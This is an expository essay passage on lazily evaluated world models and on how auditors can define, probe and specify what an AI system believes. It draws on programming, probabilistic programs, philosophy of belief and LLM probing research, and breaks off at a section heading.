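# On-demand simulation: finding out and specifying what an AI system represents

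## What it means to build a model on demand

On-demand simulation means computing part of a model of the world only when a query requires it. A query is any question or decision that depends on that part, such as a user's request for a fact or a chess program's turn to move. An AI system that works this way stores a generator, which is a compact procedure that can produce the details, rather than a complete model of its surroundings. It runs the generator when a query arrives. Much of what people want to inspect or control is therefore not written down anywhere, which matters when they have to check what the system believes or specify what it should believe.

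The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. The paper defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with finite computing resources. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and plans with a model of what its actions do, use the term more narrowly. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), they usually mean a learned transition model (a function that predicts the next state) together with a predictor of reward. In a looser sense that covers all of these, a world model is whatever a system stores and computes with to answer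 questions about its surroundings.

### An infinite list in finite memory

The basic technique comes from programming. A computer can hold an infinite list in finite memory if it stores a rule for producing the list instead of the list itself. *Streams*, a section of Abelson and Sussman's textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, does this for the positive integers. The computer stores the number 1 paired with a "promise" to produce the integers from 2 onward, but it hasn't produced any of those integers yet. When asked for the second element, it carries out the promise and gets another pair, made up of the number 2 and a promise to produce the integers from 3 onward. To reach the hundredth element, it carries out ninety-nine promises and leaves the next one untouched.

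Programmers call this lazy evaluation. The program postpones a computation until its result is needed, then keeps the result for reuse. This can save a lot of work. Suppose someone wants the second prime number between 10,000 and 1,000,000. A program that builds the whole list of primes first tests almost a million integers, then uses only one of the primes it finds. A lazy program tests ten integers and stops at 10,009. *Why Functional Programming Matters* (Hughes, 1984) describes such programs as a generator that could produce any number of candidates, even infinitely many, and a selector that chooses among them. The generator produces only as many candidates as the selector uses.

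Memoization means storing a result the first time the computer works it out, so that every later request gets the same value. According to Bewig's library specification *Streams*, Peter Landin described lazy lists, which postpone computation, in 1965 without memoization, and it became a standard feature about a decade later. For a list of integers, memoization only saves time, because the third integer is 3 however often it is computed.

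Memoization changes the meaning of a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices. Each run produces one possible state of affairs, and the program as a whole represents a probability distribution over them. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, give the example of a function that takes a person and flips a fair coin to return blue or brown as that person's eye colour. If a program requests Bob's eye colour twice, the two answers will differ half the time, even though his eye colour should stay the same. The memoized version flips the coin once per person and returns the stored answer from then on. Storing the result also matters when a program compares a coin flip with itself. If the computer postpones the flip by copying the instruction to flip into both sides of the comparison, it flips twice, and the results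 differ half the time.

Nobody has to list the people in advance. *Generative models*, a chapter of the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, points out that the eye-colour program covers an infinite set of possible people and generates a person's colour only when something requests it. The colour then stays the same for the rest of that run, and a new run draws new colours. The documentation of LazyPPL, a programming library for such models, instead describes memoization as drawing a colour for every possible person at the start, with each draw computed only when it is needed. The two descriptions give every sequence of answers the same probability, so asking questions can't distinguish them. But they differ on whether Bob had an eye colour before anyone asked, which bears on what should count as a belief.

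### Why the world does not fit in memory

Saving resources is one reason for an AI system to build models on demand, but a stronger one is that the system is part of the world and can't store a copy of the world in full detail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a video-game player, who is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in his mind, with an agent that lives inside the environment it is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed copy of the world would include the agent and all of its memory, and that same memory would have to hold the whole copy.

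Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent inside the world might still have the right model of it. The agent could know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. The rules may be short enough to fit easily inside the agent, but a copy of the world with an entry for every detail will not fit, so the agent has to leave most of the rules' consequences uncomputed.

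*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of the size limit for an agent that is itself a computation running inside a larger one. Its environments can run any algorithm and apply the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change according to their eight neighbours. An agent in such an environment occupies a finite patch, and the size of its internal state limits its capacity. However large the patch is, some patterns of input and output are beyond the agent. The paper focuses on learning, and shows that an agent pursuing the objective the paper proposes does worse than it could if it ever stops adapting. This is compatible with lazy evaluation, but it makes the agent harder to inspect, because the generator may have changed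 since the last query.

The essay *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, compares three ways of storing a probabilistic model. The crudest lists every possible state of the world with its probability, which takes 2^100 entries (about 1.3 × 10^30) for a toy world of 100 yes-or-no variables. The second is a causal diagram, which draws arrows from causes to effects and stores, for each variable, only how it depends on its direct causes. If each variable has at most two direct causes, it needs at most four probabilities, so 400 numbers are enough for the toy world. But a diagram still grows in proportion to the world it describes, and a diagram of the real world would not fit in any agent. The third way is to write the model as a program. If all 100 variables follow the same rule, the program states the rule once, and it would be barely longer for a million variables.

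A program can be much shorter than the world it generates only if that world contains repetition. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million random bits has any description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, and no generator could do much better on a world that random. Lazy world models rely on the assumption that the actual world is full of repetition. One car is much like another, so a model of the second can reuse most of the model of the first. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) suggests that people also build detail as they need it.

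### A causal diagram from four lines

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the third way with a model that computes a factorial (4 × 3 × 2 × 1, for instance). Put into words, and with two of the variables renamed, it has four lines:

- *n* is 4.
- *base* is 1.
- *rest* is the *result* of a copy of this same model in which *n* is one smaller.
- *result* is *base* if *n* is 0, and otherwise *n* times *rest*.

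Causal modellers call the copying step in the third line an intervention, written "do". It sets one variable in a model by hand and leaves every other rule as it was.

When we query the model for *result*, the answer depends on *rest* because *n* is 4, and *rest* depends on the result of a copy in which *n* is 3. That copy depends on another in which *n* is 2, and so on until *n* is 0. In the last copy, *result* is *base*, which is 1. From that copy back to the original model, the results are 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24.

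The five copies have four variables each, twenty in all, but answering the query required computing only fifteen. The other five were *base* in the upper four copies and *rest* in the bottom one. Skipping *rest* matters more, because its value is the result of a copy in which *n* is −1, which refers to a copy in which *n* is −2, and so on without end. The four lines therefore define an infinite causal diagram. A computer that tried to fill in every variable would never return an answer, whereas lazy evaluation returns 24 after a few steps.

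We can also use the diagram to work out cases that never arise in an ordinary run. Setting *rest* to 10 by hand in the top copy makes *result* 40. Setting *base* to 2 in the top copy leaves *result* at 24, because the copies further down come from the original model, where *base* is 1. Editing the stored line itself so that *base* is 2 makes *result* 48. Changing one part of the model is therefore different from changing the generator, even when the two changes look alike on the page. If the computer has memoized the old answer, the next query will still return 24 unless something clears it, although the generator now implies 48. Wentworth and Lorell expect realistic agents to keep stored results like this and sometimes to end up with inconsistent beliefs because of them.

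Nothing in the factorial model is random, but replacing a fixed value with a random draw turns the same few lines into a probabilistic causal model, with "do" working as before. We can't assume, though, that every program is equivalent to a causal diagram. In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019), Ibeling and Icard study models that do not fix the number of variables in advance. They note that models given by programs and models given by equations generally differ, both in concept and in the laws of reasoning they obey. They then define one class of each kind and show that the two classes support the same conditional claims. Outside those classes, equivalence has to be shown separately. They also warn that for rich probabilistic programs there may be no general method for checking whether a conditional claim holds.

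Most variables in a realistic world model are latent, meaning that the system infers them and never observes them directly. Biologists of the early twentieth century, for example, saw that certain species shared many traits and inferred a common ancestry they had not observed. Latent variables make a model simpler, but a model without them may fit the evidence equally well. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a loaded die, one model has a latent variable for the die's bias, while another has no such variable and treats the rolls as correlated in some complicated way. Both models make the same predictions, so a system's forecasts of the next roll cannot show whether it "believes in" the bias.

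Observations add a difficulty because an estimate of next month's fuel price, unlike the integers in the infinite list, may have to change with the news. Ideally, a lazy system would update only the parts of its model that an observation bears on. Most observations bear on very little, as when a bird passing the window has no effect on the price of fuel. Wentworth and Lorell expect that updates passed along the diagram from one variable to the next will usually fade out after a short distance. They also say that nobody yet knows exactly what algorithm would do this for a large model.

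### Three kinds of system that compute on demand

Planning programs worked on demand long before they learned their own models. Hughes uses the game tree, which contains every position that can follow from the present one and may be infinite. His program builds branches only as the search reaches them and discards them afterward, so it never holds the whole tree in memory. It never evaluates some positions. Suppose the program's first move leads to positions worth 1 and 2, its second move leads to one worth 0 and another it has not yet examined, and the opponent will pick whichever is worse for the program. The first move guarantees 1, while the second guarantees at most 0 whatever the unexamined position is worth, so the program chooses the first without evaluating that position.

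A planner such as DeepMind's MuZero replaces the written rules of the game with a learned transition model and applies that model repeatedly to predict a sequence of future states, a process called unrolling. A tool-calling language model can send part of the work to an outside program, such as a search engine or a calculator. The program's reply is added to the text from which the model produces its answer.

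| Kind of system | What it stores | What triggers computation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic program | The program text, including rules for random choices, and any observations | A request for a variable's value or probability | Memoized values, until the run ends; the program text stays the same |
| Planner with a learned model | Network weights that predict what follows an action and how good it is | The need to choose an action | The chosen action; the imagined states usually vanish, though a training run keeps a summary of the search |
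| Tool-calling language model | Network weights and the text of the conversation so far | A prompt, or a tool's reply | The conversation, including tool replies that stay in it, and anything the tools changed outside, such as a file |

Only the probabilistic program can be lazy in the programmer's full sense, computing an answer when it is first needed and reusing it for the rest of the run. A planner that has discarded its search will simulate the future again at the next move. A language model in a new conversation may word its tool call differently, receive a different reply, and answer the same question differently.

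### The auditor and the specifier

Detail that a system has not yet built makes it harder both to find out what the system believes and to specify what it should believe. An auditor's question may cause the system to build the answer, and the answer alone does not show whether anything had determined it beforehand. A specifier has to use the generator to control an unlimited number of details that no one will ever list, including latent variables that may correspond to nothing in the world.

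The eye-colour program shows both difficulties. An auditor who requests Bob's eye colour and gets "blue" has learned his eye colour in that run, but the program gives blue and brown equal odds, so the next run may return brown. A specifier who wants Bob's eyes to be brown can add a line about Bob, but making children's eyes resemble their parents' requires rewriting the rule that assigns eye colour, so that it covers people nobody has named yet.

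## Choosing what counts as a belief

An auditor who reports that a system believes something has applied some definition of belief, and different definitions give different reports on the same system. For example, 4,817 times 36 is 173,412, which is more than 170,000. If nobody has ever asked an AI system whether the product exceeds 170,000, the definition determines whether the system counts as having believed so all along.

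The system may hold a table of products with 173,412 in the right cell. It then has a stored belief, meaning content that was in the system before the query arrived. If it has no table but has a working routine for long multiplication, it has an implied belief, because the routine already fixes the answer even though nobody has run it on these numbers. A system might also do something closer to guessing and reply "yes" seven times in ten. That "yes" is a constructed answer, meaning that it first exists when the system replies and that the system could have replied differently.

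What a routine implies depends on how it runs. Suppose a fault makes it drop the carried digits whenever it multiplies by a single digit. It gets 24,862 for 4,817 × 6 (the correct figure is 28,902) and 124,310 for 4,817 × 30 (the correct figure is 144,510). It adds the two, gets 149,172, and answers "no". The same system may store a correct textbook explanation of carrying. Its generator then implies one answer and its stored text implies the other, and the auditor has to say which one the report describes.

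An implied belief need not follow from any stored sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, although its code contains no instruction to do so and nothing from which one could quickly derive it. The habit comes from many features of the program acting together.

### Explicit belief, implicit belief and omniscience

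Logicians met this problem early, because the standard formal model of belief counts far too much as belief. In the model that Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. The truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so every agent believes all of them, including that 4,817 × 36 exceeds 170,000. More generally, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a problem known as logical omniscience. For example, a logically omniscient beginner at chess would know whether White can force a win as soon as they learned the rules.

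One solution is to treat mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker holds that people learn that a sentence such as "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. Whether it does can differ between possible worlds, because the symbols could have meant something else. Few philosophers have accepted this view.

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which the agent actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that would have to be true if the explicit ones were. It defines both using situations, which are like possible worlds except that they may be incomplete or inconsistent. A situation can support a sentence's truth, its falsity, both or neither. Each agent has a set of situations. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation in the set supports the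 sentence's truth, and implicitly believes it if the sentence is true in every possible world compatible with at least one of those situations.

Every explicit belief is then also an implicit one, but an agent can explicitly believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" without explicitly believing *q*. This is possible because the conditional means "either not *p*, or *q*", so a situation that supports both *p* and not-*p* makes it true while leaving *q* open. For example, if we write out the rules of multiplication as a list of statements about single digits, a system can explicitly believe every statement on the list but only implicitly believe that 4,817 × 36 exceeds 170,000.

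But explicit belief in this sense still doesn't require storage. A situation that supports "two and two make four" also supports "two and two make four, or 4,817 × 36 exceeds 170,000". A system that explicitly believes the shorter sentence therefore explicitly believes the longer one, and infinitely many others like it, without having represented any of them. The account of ignorance is also odd, because a system that hasn't yet done the multiplication has to count as leaving room for a contradiction.

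*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) extends Levesque's logic and also proposes another in which, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Awareness thus filters the agent's implicit beliefs. An auditor can apply a similar filter based on computation, counting as beliefs only the consequences that the system can reach with a fixed amount of it.

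Philosophers have a looser version of the same idea. You believe that the number of planets is less than 9, less than 10, less than 11 and so on, and you can't have stored all of these separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common answer is that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they have stored. But swiftness comes in degrees, so this gives no sharp line between what someone implicitly believes and what they could merely work out.

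Multiplying 4,817 by 36 shows how much depends on where an auditor draws that line. Suppose the auditor limits the number of single-digit multiplications a system can use. With two, the system can round down to 4,000 × 30 and up to 5,000 × 40, which puts the product between 120,000 and 200,000 but doesn't show whether it exceeds 170,000. With four, it can multiply 48 by 36 and add two zeros to get 172,800, so the full product must be more than 170,000. Long multiplication takes eight. So with a limit of four, a system that can round implicitly believes that the product exceeds 170,000 but not that it is 173,412. A system that knows only long multiplication believes neither until the limit reaches eight.

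### Retrieving a belief and forming one

Robert Audi's 1994 essay "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" draws the line elsewhere. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't thinking about, and needs only to retrieve. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. Someone who can multiply but has never thought about 4,817 × 36 has only a disposition to believe that it exceeds 170,000. On this view, a system with a flawless multiplication routine also has no belief about the product until it has run the routine, whatever its budget.

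The distinction assumes that remembering means retrieving something stored. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues that human memory doesn't work that way. Psychologists have found that people keep roughly the gist of what they take in and rebuild the rest when they recall it, using material from the context, such as the wording of the question. A further process then determines whether they accept the result. Frise says memory is more like a factory than a storehouse. He concludes that if having a belief requires a stored representation with the same content, people have no stored beliefs, and the dispositional side of Audi's distinction is empty.

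Frise offers a repair for anyone who finds that hard to accept. A person believes something in a derivative sense if he is disposed to believe it and to think that he believed it before, and isn't disposed to think that his latest attitude to it was anything other than belief. Frise tests this on an example from Alvin Goldman, a train passenger who has woken from a nap but hasn't opened his eyes. The passenger would form many beliefs about the landscape by opening them, but he doesn't have those beliefs yet. This fits the repaired account, because when he looks, he won't think he believed any of it before. On the same account, a person doesn't believe the answer to the multiplication before working it out, because on reaching 173,412 he won't think he already believed it.

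The objection matters little for ordinary software, because a memoized product stays in memory unaltered and an auditor can look it up. It matters more for neural networks, whose weights have no separate entry for each fact. The repair is also weakest for neural networks, because it relies on a sense of having believed the thing before, and a language model can produce the words "I already knew that" whether or not they are true.

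### Notebooks and calculators

So far we have treated the system's boundary as fixed. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's beliefs can lie partly outside their body. In its example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, looks up the address in it and walks there too. The notebook entry plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

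In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark restates the conditions a resource such as a reference book must meet for its contents to count as a person's beliefs. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must more or less automatically endorse what he finds in it, and he must be able to access the information easily when he needs it. Mobile access to Google fails, in Clark's judgement, because people don't automatically endorse what it returns. The original essay also considered requiring that the person had endorsed the information in the past, and Gunn includes this condition in a summary of Clark's later criteria.

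If Otto had once checked the product and written "4,817 × 36 = 173,412" in his notebook, the entry could meet all these conditions. He would then believe, about as much as someone who had memorised the product, that it exceeds 170,000. A calculator, by contrast, contains no entry for the product until someone presses the keys. Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's claim that a calculator can belong to a person's processing from their more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. If we apply that division to an AI system, a notebook adds to its store and a calculator adds to its generator. With the calculator, the product becomes an implied belief of the larger system, but it still fails the test of past endorsement because nobody has ever considered it.

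Clark says the most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he reads it. Clark replies that we could also describe Inga as believing only that her memory holds the address. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing, and he thinks it explains nothing about Otto either. His reply seems right for an entry that already exists, but it doesn't help with the calculator. Before a system sends 4,817 × 36 to a calculator, there is no entry inside or outside it that could have been guiding its behaviour. We can fairly say that the system believed only that the calculator would give it the answer.

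### Four standards for language models

Researchers usually measure how strongly people believe things by paying them for accurate forecasts or offering them bets. They can't do either with a language model, but they can read and edit everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for beliefs in the model's internal states with a probe. A probe is a separate, usually small, model that receives some of the numbers the language model computes while processing a sentence. From those numbers alone, it predicts whether the language model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling what a probe finds belief-like, all of which can be met to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

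The numbers a probe reads exist only while the model is processing the sentence. So even this method queries the system and examines the result. This raises the question of which of the standards such short-lived content can meet.

A probe can meet the standard of accuracy, which requires its verdicts to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. The standard matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Arithmetic is convenient for checking accuracy, since a computer can supply the product for all 810,000 pairings of a four-digit number with a two-digit one. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that scored over 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes were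 detecting something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

Short-lived content can also meet the standard of use, which requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to output. Researchers test this by altering the representation while the model is processing a query. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, changed its internal representation from true to false, and checked whether its answer got worse. We could run the same test on a model that has a budget of $170,000 and an order for 36 machines at $4,817 each. If the model works out that the order is over budget and therefore declines it, editing "over budget" to "within budget" should make it approve. If it still declines, the representation didn't determine the decision. If the model approves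 the order without multiplying, it had no such content to use.

Coherence requires the model's beliefs to be consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They should stay the same when a question is rephrased, and the method of measurement should also work on sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". A single answer can't meet this standard, since it needs something to agree with. Suppose we ask in one conversation whether 4,817 × 36 exceeds 170,000, and in a new one whether 36 × 4,817 is at most 170,000. If the answers repeatedly fit together, the explanation must be something both conversations shared, which is mainly the model's weights. Regular coherence is therefore some evidence of an implied belief. An auditor can test for it without knowing the right answer, which is very useful outside arithmetic. But coherence is weak evidence on its own. Herrmann and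 Levinstein point out that a probe can satisfy it while tracking something else, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

Uniformity also depends on what persists between queries. It requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities can also detect whether the model represents a multiplication as correct. A model that builds every answer on demand can meet this requirement if it builds them all in the same format. The existing evidence weighs slightly against a shared format, since Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern marking truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. Without it, a probe trained where the answers are known can't be used to find the model's beliefs where they aren't.

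They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Within a conversation, once the model has written "173,412" in a reply, it reads that number again before its next reply, so what began as a constructed answer is now a stored belief. Unless something saves the conversation for later use, the belief lasts only until the conversation ends.

### Whether incoherence is a fault

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model's training determines whether an auditor should count contradictory answers about the product as a failure. A belief is defective if it is false. But the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are meant to match the text, and internet text often contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces the contradictions is working correctly. If further training rewards truthful answers, those states are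 then meant to be true. Because the truth is consistent, norms of coherence then apply.

One objection is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always the truth. Hofweber and colleagues raise this themselves and note that a similar doubt arises about people, whose senses show them only how things appear, but they don't claim to settle it. Even if they are right, contradictions are hard to interpret in practice. Most models that people use have had both kinds of training, so a contradiction may be a lapse in reasoning or a faithful copy of inconsistent text, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

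They also give a definition of credence, or strength of belief. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities it gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes" or "sure". Do the same for every way of dissenting. Then:

credence in *p* = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose that for "4,817 × 36 exceeds 170,000" the model gives a probability of 0.54 to assent, 0.06 to dissent, and 0.40 to replies that do neither. Its credence is 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 0.9. If it gives 0.24 to assent and 0.56 to dissent for the negated sentence, its credence in that sentence is 0.3. The two credences add up to 1.2, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

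Hofweber and colleagues argue that a truthful model should have coherent credences, appealing to a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998. The theorem shows that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has less error whatever the facts are. The Brier score measures this error by squaring each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one) and adding up the squares. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 that a product exceeds 170,000 and credence 0.3 that it doesn't. These credences score 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 if the product does exceed 170,000, and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 if it doesn't. The coherent credences 0.8 and 0.2 score 0.08 and 1.28, which is better in both cases.

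Taken to its conclusion, this argument again implies that the system should be omniscient. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and if we treat arithmetic the same way, even a credence of 0.9 in an arithmetical truth is too low. An auditor who doesn't want to fault a system for not knowing all of mathematics can hold it only to conditions it could check within its budget, such as that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

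The definition applies to every sentence, including those nobody has asked about, because the weights fix the probabilities in advance. By this measure the model had a credence of 0.9 all along. That credence is an implied belief, but the particular "yes" the model produces is still a constructed answer, since it could have been "no". Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief" and say the method won't work for a model that has learned to lie. The method also captures only what the model would reply straight away. A model that writes out its working first may reach 173,412 every time and still have an immediate credence of 0.9.

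### Three choices to write down first

An auditor cannot determine which of these accounts to use by inspecting the system, but most of the disagreement about the multiplication comes from three choices. The auditor can make these choices openly and record them before the first query.

The record should state the system's boundary, including whether the audit covers the model alone or the model with its tools, and which notes or saved conversations the system can read. A model that gets four-digit products wrong by itself may get them all right with a calculator, and then the belief belongs to the model and calculator together. Tests of commitment also need this boundary, because they look for facts that fixed the answer before the query, and the boundary determines where to look.

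The auditor also has to decide how much computation to allow for each query, including steps, written working and tool calls. If none is allowed, only what the system has stored counts as a belief, but if there is no limit, any system with a correct multiplication routine counts as knowing the product of any two numbers.

What counts as a belief also depends on which queries are used and how they are worded. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this choice part of the definition. They set internal states aside and measure a model's beliefs by how consistently it answers questions from a chosen collection. In one experiment they used triples such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings", and counted how often a model that accepted the first two also accepted the third. They warn that consistency on one collection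 may not carry over to another. Results on multiplication questions also depend on the collection. Rounding 9,876 × 98 down to 9,000 × 90 gives 810,000, which is enough to show that the product exceeds 170,000. A system that can only round will therefore do well on a collection full of such easy cases, and badly on one where every product is close to 170,000. An auditor who picks the queries after seeing some answers can get either result.

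For the multiplication, the record might specify that the model has a calculator but no web search, and is allowed one tool call and 500 words of working per query. It might also specify a test of 1,000 products drawn at random from the 810,000, each compared with 170,000 in two wordings, with a new conversation each time. These details give "The system believes that 4,817 × 36 exceeds 170,000" a definite meaning. If the auditor takes away the calculator and allows no working, they may reach the opposite conclusion about the same weights.

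## Reading beliefs from a lazily evaluated probabilistic program

An auditor can read a lazily evaluated probabilistic program more exactly than any other on-demand system. The program's text fixes the probability of every answer it can give, including answers to questions nobody has asked, and an auditor can often calculate or bound that probability. The probability is an implied belief of the program, while the answer from a single run is usually a constructed answer. This depends on lazy evaluation leaving the probabilities unchanged, which it doesn't do for every program.

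*Lazy Knowledge Compilation for Discrete PPLs* (Bowers, Lew and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of lazy evaluation in probabilistic programming to a 1997 paper by Daphne Koller, David McAllester and Avi Pfeffer. Pfeffer later built IBAL, a language that could answer queries about infinitely large models as long as, given the observations, only a finite part of the model had to be considered. Similarly, a parser can apply a grammar with infinitely many sentences to one finite sentence. Most later systems gave up lazy evaluation, according to Bowers and colleagues. LazyPPL, the library whose account of memoization was discussed earlier, returned to it, and *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (Dash, Kaddar and colleagues, 2022) worked out the mathematics behind it.

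### One coin and three evaluation orders

Castellan and Paquet (2026), in *Lazy Intermediate Representations for Algebraic Effects*, use a small program to show what can go wrong. The program flips a fair coin, calls the result *x*, and returns the pair (*x*, *x*).

A computer can flip the coin as soon as it reaches that instruction and copy the result into both places. With lazy evaluation and memoization, it waits to flip the coin until something first reads *x*, then reuses the result. It can also flip again at each use, as in the earlier example of a coin flip compared with itself. The chance of two heads is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

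| | Flip at once | Flip when needed, then store | Flip again at each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of two heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of two tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of one of each | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Flips made if nothing reads the pair | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who has the program but doesn't know how the computer evaluates it can't tell whether the two places always match. Requesting one place at a time won't help, because each place comes up heads half the time under all three orders. The auditor has to request both places in the same run.

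*Semantic Foundations for Laziness in Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Castellan, Hirschowitz and Paquet, 2026) explains the difference by splitting a random choice into two steps, creating a named random variable with its odds attached and reading it. The program must create the variable exactly once each time it reaches the flip, but can then read it at any time, any number of times, or never. Re-running the flip is a mistake because it creates a second coin when the program describes only one.

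### When postponing a computation is safe

Lazy evaluation can behave differently from immediate evaluation even when it stores results. Suppose a program prints "a" while it computes the first member of a pair, prints "b" while it computes the second, and then returns only the first. Immediate evaluation prints both letters, but lazy evaluation prints only "a" because nothing needs the second member.

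A coin flip is different, because if a program ignores the result, we can delete the flip without changing anything else. Effects that can be deleted when their results are ignored are called affine. Castellan and Paquet prove that for any affine effect, their lazy interpreter gives the same results with the same probabilities as immediate evaluation. The proof extends to programs that pass functions around internally, as long as the inputs and the final result are ordinary data. It doesn't cover printing, or a language model's tool call that changes a file.

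Dash and colleagues also rely on the order of random choices not mattering. Swapping two choices that don't depend on each other leaves the joint distribution of the results unchanged. Auditors need this property because a lazy program makes its choices in whatever order their questions require. A program that numbered people in the order they were asked about would lack this property.

Some programs keep hidden records, yet the distribution of their results doesn't depend on the order of requests. For example, LazyPPL can draw a random smooth curve from a Gaussian process, in which the heights at nearby points are correlated. Suppose the heights at two points each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If someone requests the height at one point and gets 1, the program stores it and draws the other height from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² =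 0.36. If the other point is requested first, the program applies the same rule in reverse. The joint distribution of the two heights is the same either way, although a particular run may produce different numbers.

An auditor can therefore ignore the evaluation order if three conditions hold. Castellan and Paquet write them as equations between programs, where *M* and *M′* are computations and *N* is the rest of the program:

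- Repeated requests agree: "let *x* = *M* in (*x*, *x*)" equals "let *x* = *M* in let *y* = *M* in (*x*, *y*)".
- Dropping an unused computation changes nothing: "let *x* = *M* in *N*" equals *N*, if *N* doesn't use *x*.
- Order doesn't matter: "let *x* = *M* in let *y* = *M′* in *N*" equals the same program with *M′* computed before *M*, if neither depends on the other.

All three hold when *M* reads a coin that already has a name. If *M* creates a new coin each time, the equation for repeated requests fails, because the probability of two heads is 1/2 on its left side and 1/4 on its right.

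In LazyPPL, we can also say definitely whether Bob had an eye colour before anyone asked. The library represents a probability distribution as a function that takes an infinite tree of random numbers and returns a result. Each random choice in the program uses its own place in the tree, so fixing the tree fixes every answer, requested or not. How the computer gets the random numbers doesn't change the odds of each colour, but it does affect whether Bob's colour was settled before the query. If the computer grows the tree from a stored seed, the seed is a commitment, meaning a fact that settles the colour before the query, and an auditor with a copy of the seed could work it out in advance. If the computer instead takes each number from a physical source of noise at the moment of the request, nothing settled the colour beforehand. If it takes the next number from a single list, Bob's colour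 may depend on whom the auditor asked about first.

### A finite question about an infinite process

A lazy program can describe an infinite process and still compute answers about it, because it can drop unused choices. Dash and colleagues prove this for an endless stream of independent draws from one distribution. A program that defines the whole stream and returns its third and seventh entries is equal to a program that makes two draws and returns them.

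They use the result to define a Poisson process, which scatters points at random along a line that starts at 0 and never ends. The points could represent the times at which calls reach a switchboard. The generator draws an endless stream of gaps from an exponential distribution and adds them up to get the positions of the points. At a rate of 1, the average gap is 1.

Suppose the query is how many points fall before 4. In one run, the first four gaps might be 0.9, 1.6, 0.7 and 1.3, which puts the points at 0.9, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.5. The computer can stop at 4.5 because gaps are never negative, so no later point can fall before 4. It returns 3 after four draws and leaves the rest of the stream uncomputed. The count can vary between runs and has a Poisson distribution with mean 4. The probability of finding no points before 4 is therefore e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, which an auditor can calculate without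 running the program.

Without lazy evaluation, the programmer has to cut the process off somewhere. Dash and colleagues object that the programmer must then adjust the cut-off by hand in every larger model that uses the process. For example, if one of those models squeezes a random curve to half its width, its value at 8 comes from position 16 of the original, so the original must extend at least that far. A cut-off can also mislead an auditor. If the process stops at 10, an auditor who queries the stretch from 10 to 20 will find that the program implies it is certainly empty, but only because someone chose 10 as a convenient place to stop.

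### Bounds from a partly built model

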